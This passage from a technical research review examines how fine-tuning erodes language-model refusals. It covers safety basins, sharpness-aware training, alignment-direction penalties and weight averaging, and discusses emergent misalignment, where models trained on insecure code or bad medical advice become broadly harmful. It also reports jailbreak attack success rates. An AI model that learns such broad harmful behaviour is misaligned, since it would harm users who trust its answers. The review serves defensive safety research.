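Weight decay has little time to act in such short runs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives a typical strength of about 0.05 and finds that changing it had a small and noisy effect on the loss. At a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, a strength of 0.05 shrinks a weight by 0.05% over 1,000 steps. By the formula above, shrinking it to 1% of its size would take about 9 million steps. With LoRA at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, it would take about 460,000 steps, still far more than in an ordinary run.

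Stronger weight decay might not make fine-tuning safer. In full fine-tuning, it pulls the weights towards zero, which could erase what the model learned in pretraining. In LoRA, it pulls the model back towards its original weights, which favours a solution that needs only a small change. Power and colleagues found that decay towards the starting weights also helped their networks generalize, though less than decay towards zero. But when models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the solution with the smaller change was the broadly harmful one. Stronger decay in LoRA might therefore make the harmful behaviour broader, or it might stop the model from learning the advice. Comparing several decay strengths at equal task skill would show which.

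Weight decay has more time to act during pretraining than during fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), 1-billion-parameter models trained with stronger decay overfitted their pretraining data less. Stronger decay also made models better at learning from later training. That could make safety training more effective, but also harmful fine-tuning.

### Delayed generalization in language models

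Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, found some evidence of delayed generalization in ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw most of its data only once. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low value, and matched each group with similar test questions. Performance on the questions rose after the loss had settled, with longer delays for harder material. The model did not begin to generalize on all the material at once.

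The sharpness of these rises is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, which made a sudden rise within each group almost certain. The delays are more informative, though they can be timed only roughly from ten checkpoints. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also found delayed generalization during pretraining, in five kinds of grammatical rule.

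In fine-tuning, many epochs can help without producing grokking. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long worked solutions. They fixed the number of steps at 51,200, with one example per step, so a run with more epochs used fewer distinct examples. The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science and, in brackets, the share of training tokens the model predicted correctly.

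| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Accuracy improved even though the loss on held-out solutions rose. Unlike in grokking, the gains came while the models were memorizing the training data and stopped once they had memorized it. Olmo3-7B's accuracy then levelled off, and Qwen3-4B's fell. Part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer, which Olmo3-7B did 24% of the time after one epoch and 89% after 32. Because the number of examples fell as the epochs rose, Qwen3-4B may have declined because it had too few examples rather than too much repetition.

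Changing the training data can also make a model generalize from what it has memorized. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models memorized facts by rote, then generalized from them after a second stage of fine-tuning taught the models what the facts meant. The generalization came from this second stage rather than from longer training on the original data.

For safety training, the evidence is only suggestive. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to draft an answer and check its safety before replying. Training for 15 epochs on only 500 examples gave strong resistance to jailbreaks. The study did not vary the number of epochs separately, so it is unclear whether repetition helped or the resistance appeared early.

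Longer training on harmless data does not seem to restore lost refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares one epoch with three on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In English tests, the extra epochs often made little difference to how many harmful requests the models answered. In tests in the fine-tuning language, some models answered fewer harmful requests after more epochs, but the paper suggests this is because they had become less capable.

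### How far the analogy with emergent misalignment goes

Emergent misalignment resembles grokking in that a broad behaviour can appear after a model seems to have learned its task. In the insecure-code runs that became misaligned, models had learned 93% of the task on average before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect the wider harm. There is also a similar explanation for why models learn the broad solution, which is that it fits bad medical advice with a smaller change to the weights than a narrow one does. Longer training can also spread such behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment returned over several epochs.

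A critical dataset size may also explain why Soligo and colleagues could produce narrow models by training many times on a tiny dataset. If storing a few bad answers takes a smaller change than becoming generally harmful, a model should memorize them. With thousands of examples, the general change becomes the smaller one. One could test this directly by continuing to train a broadly misaligned model on a handful of its own bad medical answers, with weight decay. If the analogy holds, its harmful answers to other questions should become rarer.

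The timing of the spread of harm does not fit grokking. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs lasted about 40 steps and used each example once, so the models could not have memorized the data through repetition before the harm spread. In grokking, a network that has failed on new examples of its task begins to succeed on them, but these models already wrote insecure code on new tasks, so they had generalized in the usual sense. With medical advice, the harm spread with hardly any delay. Even the longer runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* had only about 300 steps, far too few to test for grokking.

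Researchers could adapt Nanda and colleagues' method to test whether the process inside the model is similar. They would find a direction in the model's internal activity that causes misalignment at the end of training, remove it from each earlier checkpoint, and measure how well the model still does its narrow task. If removing the direction increasingly harms task performance while answers to general questions still look safe, the model is moving from a narrow solution to a broad one before its behaviour shows it. If the harm is large from the start, the model never had a narrow solution, and the delay occurs because answers to the test questions are harder to change.

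For safety training, a developer could train on the same refusal examples for 1, 5, 25 and 125 epochs, keeping the learning rate constant, and test each model on new kinds of jailbreak. Grokking would appear as better resistance to these jailbreaks long after the training loss had levelled off. The developer should also test ordinary requests, because a model that had become more likely to refuse any request would also resist more jailbreaks.

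## Flat and sharp minima, and how far safety survives a change of weights

The same change in weights can ruin one model and barely affect another. Part of the difference is sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Many researchers expect flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, to generalize better than sharp ones. Others have applied the idea to safety by asking how far an aligned model's weights can move before it stops refusing harmful requests. The answer depends heavily on the direction they move, and training for flatness has so far protected refusals only modestly.

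### How to measure sharpness

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small shift changes the loss mainly through the curvature $h$, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. Shifting one weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12 h\delta^2$$

A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

In a real network, the curvature depends on the direction in which the weights shift. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss from any shift of a given length, and average-case sharpness is the average rise over random shifts of that length. A network can tolerate random noise well and still be sensitive to a shift in one particular direction. For example, a network of 10,000 weights might have a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. A shift of length 0.1 in the worst direction raises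 the loss by 0.5, while a random shift of that length raises it by about 0.0001 on average.

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in. Near a minimum, plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\alpha h$ each step, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 1, that factor is 0.95, so the weights approach the minimum. With a curvature of 100 it is −4, so each step overshoots and lands four times as far from the minimum. The weights can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\alpha$, so a higher learning rate rules out more of the sharp minima. AdamW rescales each step, so its limit takes a different form.

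Small batches have a related effect, because their noisy gradients can push the weights out of sharp minima. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that networks trained with large batches generalized worse and settled in sharper minima.

A high learning rate flattens the loss on the new training data, but refusals depend on the loss on harmful requests. Large steps can move a model away from the weights where the loss on harmful requests is low, so the advice to protect refusals with a low learning rate can still hold.

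Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains for flatness directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta)$$

It looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst shift of length $\rho$. Finding the worst shift exactly would take too long, so SAM moves a distance $\rho$ along the gradient $g$, calculates a new gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

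$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta+\delta)$$

Each step needs two gradient calculations, which roughly doubles the cost of training.

### The dispute over flatness and generalization

The argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and in a flat minimum a slight shift raises the loss only a little. Keskar and colleagues' correlation fitted this argument, but Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network can change its sharpness without changing its outputs.

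Sharpness cannot by itself determine how well a network generalizes, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. One example is a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly and give identical outputs, but the largest curvature of the loss is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

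Adaptive sharpness avoids this by measuring each shift relative to the size of the weight:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta/|\theta|\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)$$

In the example, the adaptive version of the curvature is 2 at both points. ASAM, a variant of SAM, uses the same idea. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025), which adapts SAM to prompt writing, describes ASAM's updates as scale-invariant.

Correcting the definition of sharpness did not make it a reliable predictor of generalization. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured adaptive sharpness in image networks trained from scratch and in fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which relates images to text, and BERT, a language model. Across 56 image transformers, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness correlated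 instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which were sometimes associated with better generalization and sometimes with worse.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharper models did better on data unlike the training data in several of their settings. Refusals and emergent misalignment both concern prompts outside the fine-tuning data, so this result counts against using flatness as a general sign of safety. They also analysed a simple model and concluded that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data, in a way that researchers do not yet understand for realistic datasets.

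SAM can be useful even if sharpness is a poor predictor, because SAM also changes training in other ways. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and reports that it reduces "distribution sharpening", in which a model's answers concentrate on fewer possibilities.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how far an aligned model's weights can move at random before it stops refusing. They drew a random direction and scaled each layer's part of it, $d_i$, to the length of that layer's weights, $\theta_i$:

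$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert$$

They then added $a\hat d$ to the weights for values of $a$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and sent each altered model 80 harmful requests. At $a = 0.1$, each layer's weights move by 10% of their norm.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B all stayed about as safe as before within some distance of their original weights. Beyond that distance, their attack success rates rose in almost a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region the safety basin. General ability peaked at the original weights and declined gradually around them. The attack success rates come from keyword matching, which counts gibberish as compliance, but the models still wrote fluently where those rates were high.

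The sudden step may partly reflect how the researchers measured safety. Each model always chose its most probable token, so a refusal could weaken steadily with no visible change until a compliant opening became more probable. Guo and colleagues saw something similar after fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples. Its internal signal for refusal still grew in the late layers, but the signal for compliance ended up stronger. The underlying loss may therefore not be flat even where the attack success rate is constant.

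Peng and colleagues averaged each model's safety margin over random directions of weight change into a score called VISAGE. Llama-3-8B scored highest, followed by Llama-2-7B, Mistral and Vicuna. Before any weight changes, the four models complied with 0.19% to 2.5% of harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test barely distinguished them. Models with higher scores stayed safer after fine-tuning, although four models are too few to establish that the score predicts this. Larger models had wider basins, meaning that they stayed safe over a larger range of weight changes.

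Small weight changes disrupted successful jailbreaks more than refusals. Peng and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts written for the original model stopped working after such changes. They note that an attacker could respond by designing prompts that work on several altered copies of the model at once.

The length of pretraining may also affect how much change a model can withstand. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to fine-tuning, and can leave it performing worse after fine-tuning. Researchers could take checkpoints from several points in pretraining, give each the same safety training, and measure their safety basins. This could show whether longer pretraining also makes refusals more fragile.

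Kim, Kwak and colleagues ran a similar test, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.006 to a chat model's weights. At 0.004 the refusals had disappeared, while the model's conversation score was falling only slowly. They also plotted the loss around the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found a wide, smooth surface for harmless prompts but a narrow, steep one for harmful prompts.

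### A basin that is narrow in some directions

Fine-tuning seems to remove refusals with a smaller change to the weights than random noise needs. In Guo and colleagues' 25-step run on 100 harmless examples, the model lost most of its refusals, though an optimizer like AdamW could move a weight by only about 0.00125 in that many steps. That is less than a third of the noise level at which refusals disappeared in the test by Kim, Kwak and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that fine-tuning pushes a model towards a nearby edge of the basin.

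Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far a model's weights could move in different directions before the model became unsafe. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned chat version and called the result the alignment direction. They fine-tuned on harmful data to find a harmful direction. The table shows the distances for each model.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
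|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Even the alignment direction is safe only up to a point, because moving far enough backwards along it leads to the unaligned model.

AsFT therefore penalizes the part of the weight change that lies outside the alignment direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp\Delta W\rVert^2$$

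$C_\perp$ removes the component of the change $\Delta W$ along the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 examples of a news classification task, 10% of which they replaced with harmful examples. The model trained with ordinary LoRA gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of new malicious requests, compared with 4.0% for the model trained with AsFT. Both models classified 84.3% of the news articles correctly. When 20% of the examples were harmful, AsFT reduced the share of unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0%.

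AsFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates than two defences that rely on extra safety data. Models trained with those defences quickly became more harmful outside a narrow range of learning rates. AsFT worked well with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10, but accuracy fell at higher strengths.

It is less clear that the alignment direction itself explains the benefit. Yang and colleagues note that harmful updates are almost at right angles to it, but so are random ones, as expected in a space with so many dimensions. Penalizing movement outside a single direction also restricts nearly every way the weights could change, so the penalty may simply hold back most learning. When they penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, harmfulness stayed high, but that penalty would restrict very little. A better control would be an equally strong penalty on movement outside a random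 direction.

A later paper, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for concern about AsFT's effect on accuracy. The researchers trained six models on mathematics with several safety methods. With AsFT, Llama-2-7B-Chat's average attack success rate was 5.27% instead of 20.78%, but its mathematics accuracy was 19.71% instead of 41.17%. Accuracy was lower with AsFT in five of the six models and higher in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers were testing a rival method, and AsFT might have done better with more tuning, although they did choose a learning rate for each method.

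### How harmless training could reach the sensitive directions

If refusals depend on only a few directions among billions, most harmless training should miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training may indeed miss them at first and then curve towards them. They approximate the loss of safety near the aligned weights as

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

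where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Only movement in the directions where $F$ is large does much damage.

An example with two weights shows how the path can bend. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x+xy$, and let safety depend only on $y$, with a curvature of 100. Training starts at $x=y=0$, where the gradient is $(-1, 0)$. The first small step changes only $x$ and looks harmless. Once $x$ has grown, however, the loss can fall further if $y$ decreases. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $-t^2/2$, so the loss of safety is

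$$\tfrac12\times100\times\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = 12.5\,t^4$$

The damage is 0.05 at $t=0.25$ and 0.78 at $t=0.5$. Doubling the training time made it 16 times greater, which could look like a sudden failure.

Springer, Lee and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if the new task's loss bends the path strongly enough towards the sensitive directions. A defence that blocks those directions only at the start could therefore fail later. The researchers call the loss of safety inevitable under their conditions, but a dataset need not meet those conditions. For instance, fine-tuning on ORCA hardly changed refusals in experiments by Kim, Kwak and colleagues.

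The experiments support only part of the theory. A few directions did dominate $F$. The researchers calculated how much the weight changes from fine-tuning on seven datasets overlapped with those directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for most of the datasets that made models more harmful, but with LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Measuring how strongly the path bends would have taken too much computation, so the fourth-power growth is still a prediction.

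Guo and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate. Safety training had made the model about 100 times flatter on refusals in most layers, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased the sharpness of one part of the final layer 11.2-fold on refusals, compared with only 1.2-fold on science questions.

Guo and colleagues believe this renewed sharpness makes refusals fragile, but it could also be a result of the model becoming less likely to refuse. They estimated sharpness from the gradients that would make a refusal more probable, and those gradients grow once the model no longer gives refusals a high probability.

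### Protecting the sensitive directions

One way to protect refusals is to freeze the weights they depend on, but this can fail if they depend on many weights together. For instance, if refusals depend on the sum of two weights, freezing one still lets the other change the sum. A developer could instead express the two weights as their sum and difference, then freeze the sum and train only the difference.

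Kim, Won and colleagues apply this idea to whole layers in a method called WSR-Tune. They record the activity entering each layer as the model processes harmful requests and refusals, and find the directions $U$ in which that activity varies most. They rewrite the weights as $\widetilde W = WU$, freeze the 10% of the new coefficients that most affect refusals, and train the rest.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, WSR-Tune had an average attack success rate of 6.90% and mathematics accuracy of 38.99%, compared with 20.78% and 41.17% for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the protection came from freezing the important weights, since doing this without changing coordinates gave an attack success rate of 9.17% and accuracy of 40.41%. The new coordinates helped more in a version of Llama-2-7B with separate safety training, where freezing 10% of the original weights left attack success at 33.95%, compared with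 14.67% in the new coordinates.

Curvature can also help restore safety after fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss on harmful content kept much the same shape after fine-tuning, and concluded that the safety behaviour had shifted instead of disappearing. Their method uses curvature to raise the loss on harmful answers while leaving task performance largely unchanged. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that refusals can be recovered, since 10 safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless ones.

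*Antibody* (2026) proposes a defence applied during safety training, before anyone fine-tunes the model. It keeps the loss on harmful answers high, so that the model refuses, and makes that loss flat. A flat loss has small gradients, so later training on harmful examples should move the weights less. This flatness makes harmful behaviour harder to learn, whereas SAM is meant to find a flat minimum of the loss for whatever the model is learning.

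### Testing sharpness-aware training directly

Guo and colleagues tested whether ASAM preserves refusals during fine-tuning on Alpaca. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in its standard form and with two amounts of extra safety training. The table averages the results over these six models.

| Method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU score, 5,000 examples |
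|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 70.7% | 66.4% | 39.1% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 43.2% | 55.3% | 48.3% |
| LoRA | 7.5% | 30.3% | 67.8% |

With 100 fine-tuning examples, ASAM cut the average attack success rate from 67.8% to 25.3% for Qwen, but only from 73.6% to 61.0% for Llama. With 5,000 examples, most of the benefit was gone. LoRA protected both refusals and general knowledge better than ASAM did, without explicitly searching for flat minima.

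The comparison is not quite fair to ASAM, which used a batch size of 10 instead of 20 and so took twice as many steps at the same learning rate. The extra steps probably made forgetting worse. But the study did not measure how well each model learned to follow the Alpaca instructions, so the ASAM models may have stayed safer partly because they learned less. A fairer test would use the same batch size, try several learning rates and compare refusals at equal task skill.

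SAM could make emergent misalignment worse, because it favours flat solutions whether or not they are safe. Suppose a narrow solution has a loss of 0.98 and a curvature of 10, while a broad, harmful one has a loss of 1.00 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training would favour the narrow solution. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM would compare losses of 1.03 and 1.005 and favour the broad one. In fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the broad solution already had the lower loss and withstood noise better, so SAM might only increase its advantage.

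ASAM might instead slow the spread of harmful behaviour, since it reduced the loss of refusals and general knowledge in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which Andriushchenko co-authored, proposes measuring sharpness in future work.

To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a model on bad medical advice with AdamW alone and with SAM at several values of $\rho$, using matched controls, and compare how often the resulting models give misaligned answers to general questions at equal task skill. If SAM favours the broad solution, these answers should become more common as $\rho$ increases. Researchers could also start from a model that a KL penalty has kept narrow, remove the penalty and see whether SAM returns the model to the broad solution faster than ordinary training does.

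## Averaging and interpolating checkpoints

Developers can also combine saved copies of the weights after training, whereas sharpness-aware training changes every step of a run. Averaging checkpoints from one run smooths out noise from the last steps. Mixing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it started from can restore refusals that fine-tuning weakened, without further training. This mixing also reduces emergent misalignment, but as the original model's share increases, the broad harm fades before the narrow bad behaviour that the model was trained on.

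### Four ways to combine weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes the mean of $K$ checkpoints from one run:

$$\theta_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{t_k}$$

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) for neural networks and reported better generalization with almost no extra computation. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the older idea of averaging successive estimates from a noisy optimization process to work by Polyak and Ruppert around 1990.

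An exponential moving average (EMA) is a running average in which older weights fade at a fixed rate:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

The decay $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The weights from $k$ steps ago make up a share $(1-\eta)\eta^k$ of the average, so the average covers roughly $1/(1-\eta)$ steps. In the standard method, the average does not affect training.

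Developers can also average the final weights of $M$ separate runs that began from the same model, a combination often called a model soup:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta^{(m)}$$

Interpolation mixes the starting model $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned model $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fine-tuned model's share of the interpolation. With LoRA, interpolating multiplies the added product $BA$ by $\lambda$, giving $W_0+\lambda BA$. A developer can do this by scaling either $B$ or $A$, but not both, because scaling both would multiply their product by $\lambda^2$.

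Averaging helps when checkpoints scatter around a minimum. If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, and each checkpoint's position along it has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise adds $\tfrac12 h\sigma^2$ to the expected loss. Averaging $K$ checkpoints divides this added loss by $K$. A decaying learning rate also reduces the noise, so the two methods partly replace each other. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that training with an EMA needs less learning rate decay. Their averaged models were also more robust to wrong labels. This might help when a dataset contains a few bad examples, but they did not test safety.

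Averaging over a whole run also pulls the model back towards its starting point. If the weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, the mean of all the checkpoints would lie halfway along, where interpolation with $\lambda = 0.5$ would put it. With a learning rate that decays linearly to zero, the mean would lie two thirds of the way along. A developer who finds that an averaged model is safer should therefore compare it with an interpolated model at the same distance from the start. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether smoothing helped or the model had just moved less.

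### When averaging works

Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one. This can happen in the two-weight network from the discussion of sharpness, which has loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both fit perfectly, and their midpoint has a loss of only 0.008. The weights (−1, −1) also fit perfectly, but the midpoint between them and (1, 1) is (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5 and the network outputs zero for every input.

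Averaging works only if the loss stays low on the straight line between the models. Researchers measure this with the barrier height, which is how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

$$\text{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le a\le1}\Big[L\big(a\theta_1+(1-a)\theta_2\big) - \big(aL(\theta_1)+(1-a)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

Two models are linearly connected if there is no barrier between them. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this is usually the case when the models shared the early part of their training, or when researchers first cancel out differences that don't affect the output. In the example, flipping the sign of both weights turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1) without changing what the network computes, and the barrier disappears. In a real network, researchers can likewise reorder the neurons in a layer without changing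 the output.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applied the second approach to language models. Aligning such symmetries made it possible to interpolate meaningfully between independently trained models of up to about a billion parameters. Fine-tuned versions of one chat model usually need no alignment because they share all of their earlier training.

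### What a barrier can reveal about generalization

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found such exceptions in BERT, an older language model. They studied copies fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. They all did similarly well on ordinary test sentences, but some used the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows whenever it uses the same words. Such a model would accept that "the nurse called the doctor" implies "the doctor called the nurse".

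Juneja and colleagues took the five models that relied most on the shortcut and the five that relied least on it, and interpolated between pairs. On ordinary sentences, they found little or no loss barrier between models in the same group, but tended to find one between models from different groups. The researchers could therefore detect the difference in generalization without trick questions. A model's cluster also predicted its use of the shortcut much better than its sharpness did. They found similar clusters among models trained to recognize paraphrases.

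More training usually did not move a model out of its cluster. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the cluster that generalized better, but models deep inside either cluster became more firmly part of it. It might therefore be possible to predict a model's strategy early in a run. However, the clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary test performance, so the barrier may not reflect the shortcut alone.

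In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) gave this idea a more formal basis using image networks. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to an image leave both unaffected. In one experiment, they added a small box to each training image, and the box's position revealed the correct label. A network trained on these images relied on the box, while a network trained without boxes relied on the picture. They could connect the two networks with a curved path of low loss but not with a straight one, even after reordering neurons. They conclude that two networks use different mechanisms if a loss barrier remains on the straight line between them after accounting for symmetries.

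Two models can be linearly connected, meaning the loss stays roughly flat along the straight line between their weights, and still behave differently on new inputs. A developer therefore can't use linear connectivity as evidence that fine-tuning left a model's safety unchanged. Lubana and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a network linearly connected to its pretrained version and may fail to remove a shortcut learned in pretraining.

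These experiments suggest a test for insecure-code training, where the random seed can affect whether a model becomes detectably misaligned. A barrier between a misaligned run and an aligned one would suggest that they had learned different strategies, while the absence of a barrier would fit with one run having merely gone further than the other. No one seems to have made the same measurement between Soligo and colleagues' narrow and broad solutions yet.

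### Kim and colleagues' moving average

The best-known claim that averaging protects safety comes from Kim and colleagues, who kept an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data. Attacks succeeded 2.70% of the time after training on Dolly and 3.08% after training on Alpaca, compared with about 16% and 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. These rates were also lower than those they got by tuning the settings or by mixing in safety examples (4.81% and 9.81%). The MT-Bench score fell slightly on Dolly, from 4.46 to 4.33, and rose on Alpaca, from 4.98 to 5.38.

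The EMA also cut attack success from 63.46% to 3.08% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 1.54% on Phi-3. It was less effective against jailbreaks, where Qwen2.5-3B still complied with 70.55% of prompts, more than the 66.70% with tuned settings.

The table shows how the results on Dolly changed with the decay and with how often they updated the average.

| Decay $\eta$ | Steps between updates | MT-Bench | Attack success |
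|---|---|---|---|
| No EMA | – | 4.46 | 15.96% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.00 | 10.19% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4.33 | 2.70% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3.29 | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 3.56 | 12.12% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3.51 | 12.69% |

These decays are puzzlingly low. Under the paper's printed formula, given above, a decay of 0.25 makes the newest weights 75% of the average and the previous step's weights another 19%, so the average lags the current weights by about a third of a step. After the 900 or so steps of an epoch on Dolly, the averaged model should be almost identical to the ordinary one. The paper's setup section gives an even lower decay, 0.1, although the ablation attributes the 2.70% result to 0.25.

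An EMA needs a much higher decay to give meaningful weight to checkpoints from early in training. The last column assumes the average starts at the original weights.

| Decay $\eta$ | Steps covered | Share of the original model left after 900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 41% |

Code could have settled what the researchers did, but the paper doesn't link to any. The ablations help narrow it down, since their results can be checked against what each plausible procedure would produce.

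| Possible procedure | What it would do at $\eta=0.25$ | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average kept separately, as printed | Lag the final weights by a third of a step | Attack success should barely change |
| Same, with $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ swapped | Cover four steps | A decay of 0.01 would smooth the most, but it protected least |
| Training continues from the average | Cut the learning rate by 25% | The time between updates should make no difference |
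| Each update pulls the weights towards the original model | Keep the weights within about three steps of the start | Models trained on Dolly and Alpaca should converse about equally well, but scored 4.33 and 5.38 |

The third row follows from substituting the previous weights for the previous average. If $u$ is the optimizer's step at learning rate $\alpha$, then

$$\eta\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)(\theta_{t-1}-\alpha u) = \theta_{t-1}-(1-\eta)\,\alpha u$$

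which is an ordinary step at a lower learning rate. For the last row, suppose every step points the same way. The pull then balances the training when the weights are $(1-\eta)/\eta$ steps from the start, or three steps for $\eta = 0.25$.

The last procedure comes closest to matching the results. It explains why a higher decay gave fewer harmful answers and why less frequent updates gave more, and it fits the paper's description of the method as retaining knowledge from the original model. But it would tightly limit learning rather than average over training. A model held within three steps of its starting point could learn very little from Dolly, and MT-Bench might not reveal this.

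Under the printed formula, a decay of 0.01 makes the average 99% the newest weights, yet attack success in that run was almost six points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Either the procedure used was not the printed one, or the runs differed in some other way. The low attack success rates may well be real, but they are not good evidence that averaging caused them. A clean test would train one model, keep averages of its weights with decays of 0.99 and 0.999, and compare all three with interpolated models that have the same task skill.

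Kim and colleagues also tried simply mixing the original weights into a fine-tuned model, in shares of up to 50%. They write that a 50% share reduced attack success "by less than 3%", but the context suggests they mean *to* less than 3%. Conversation scores stayed fairly steady. Mixing is simpler than the moving average, and other researchers have found similar results.

### Restoring refusals by mixing in the original model

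In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested interpolation on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the chat version of each on reasoning, medical conversations, code or software tool use, with three seeds per task. They then mixed each fine-tuned model with its original, varying $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

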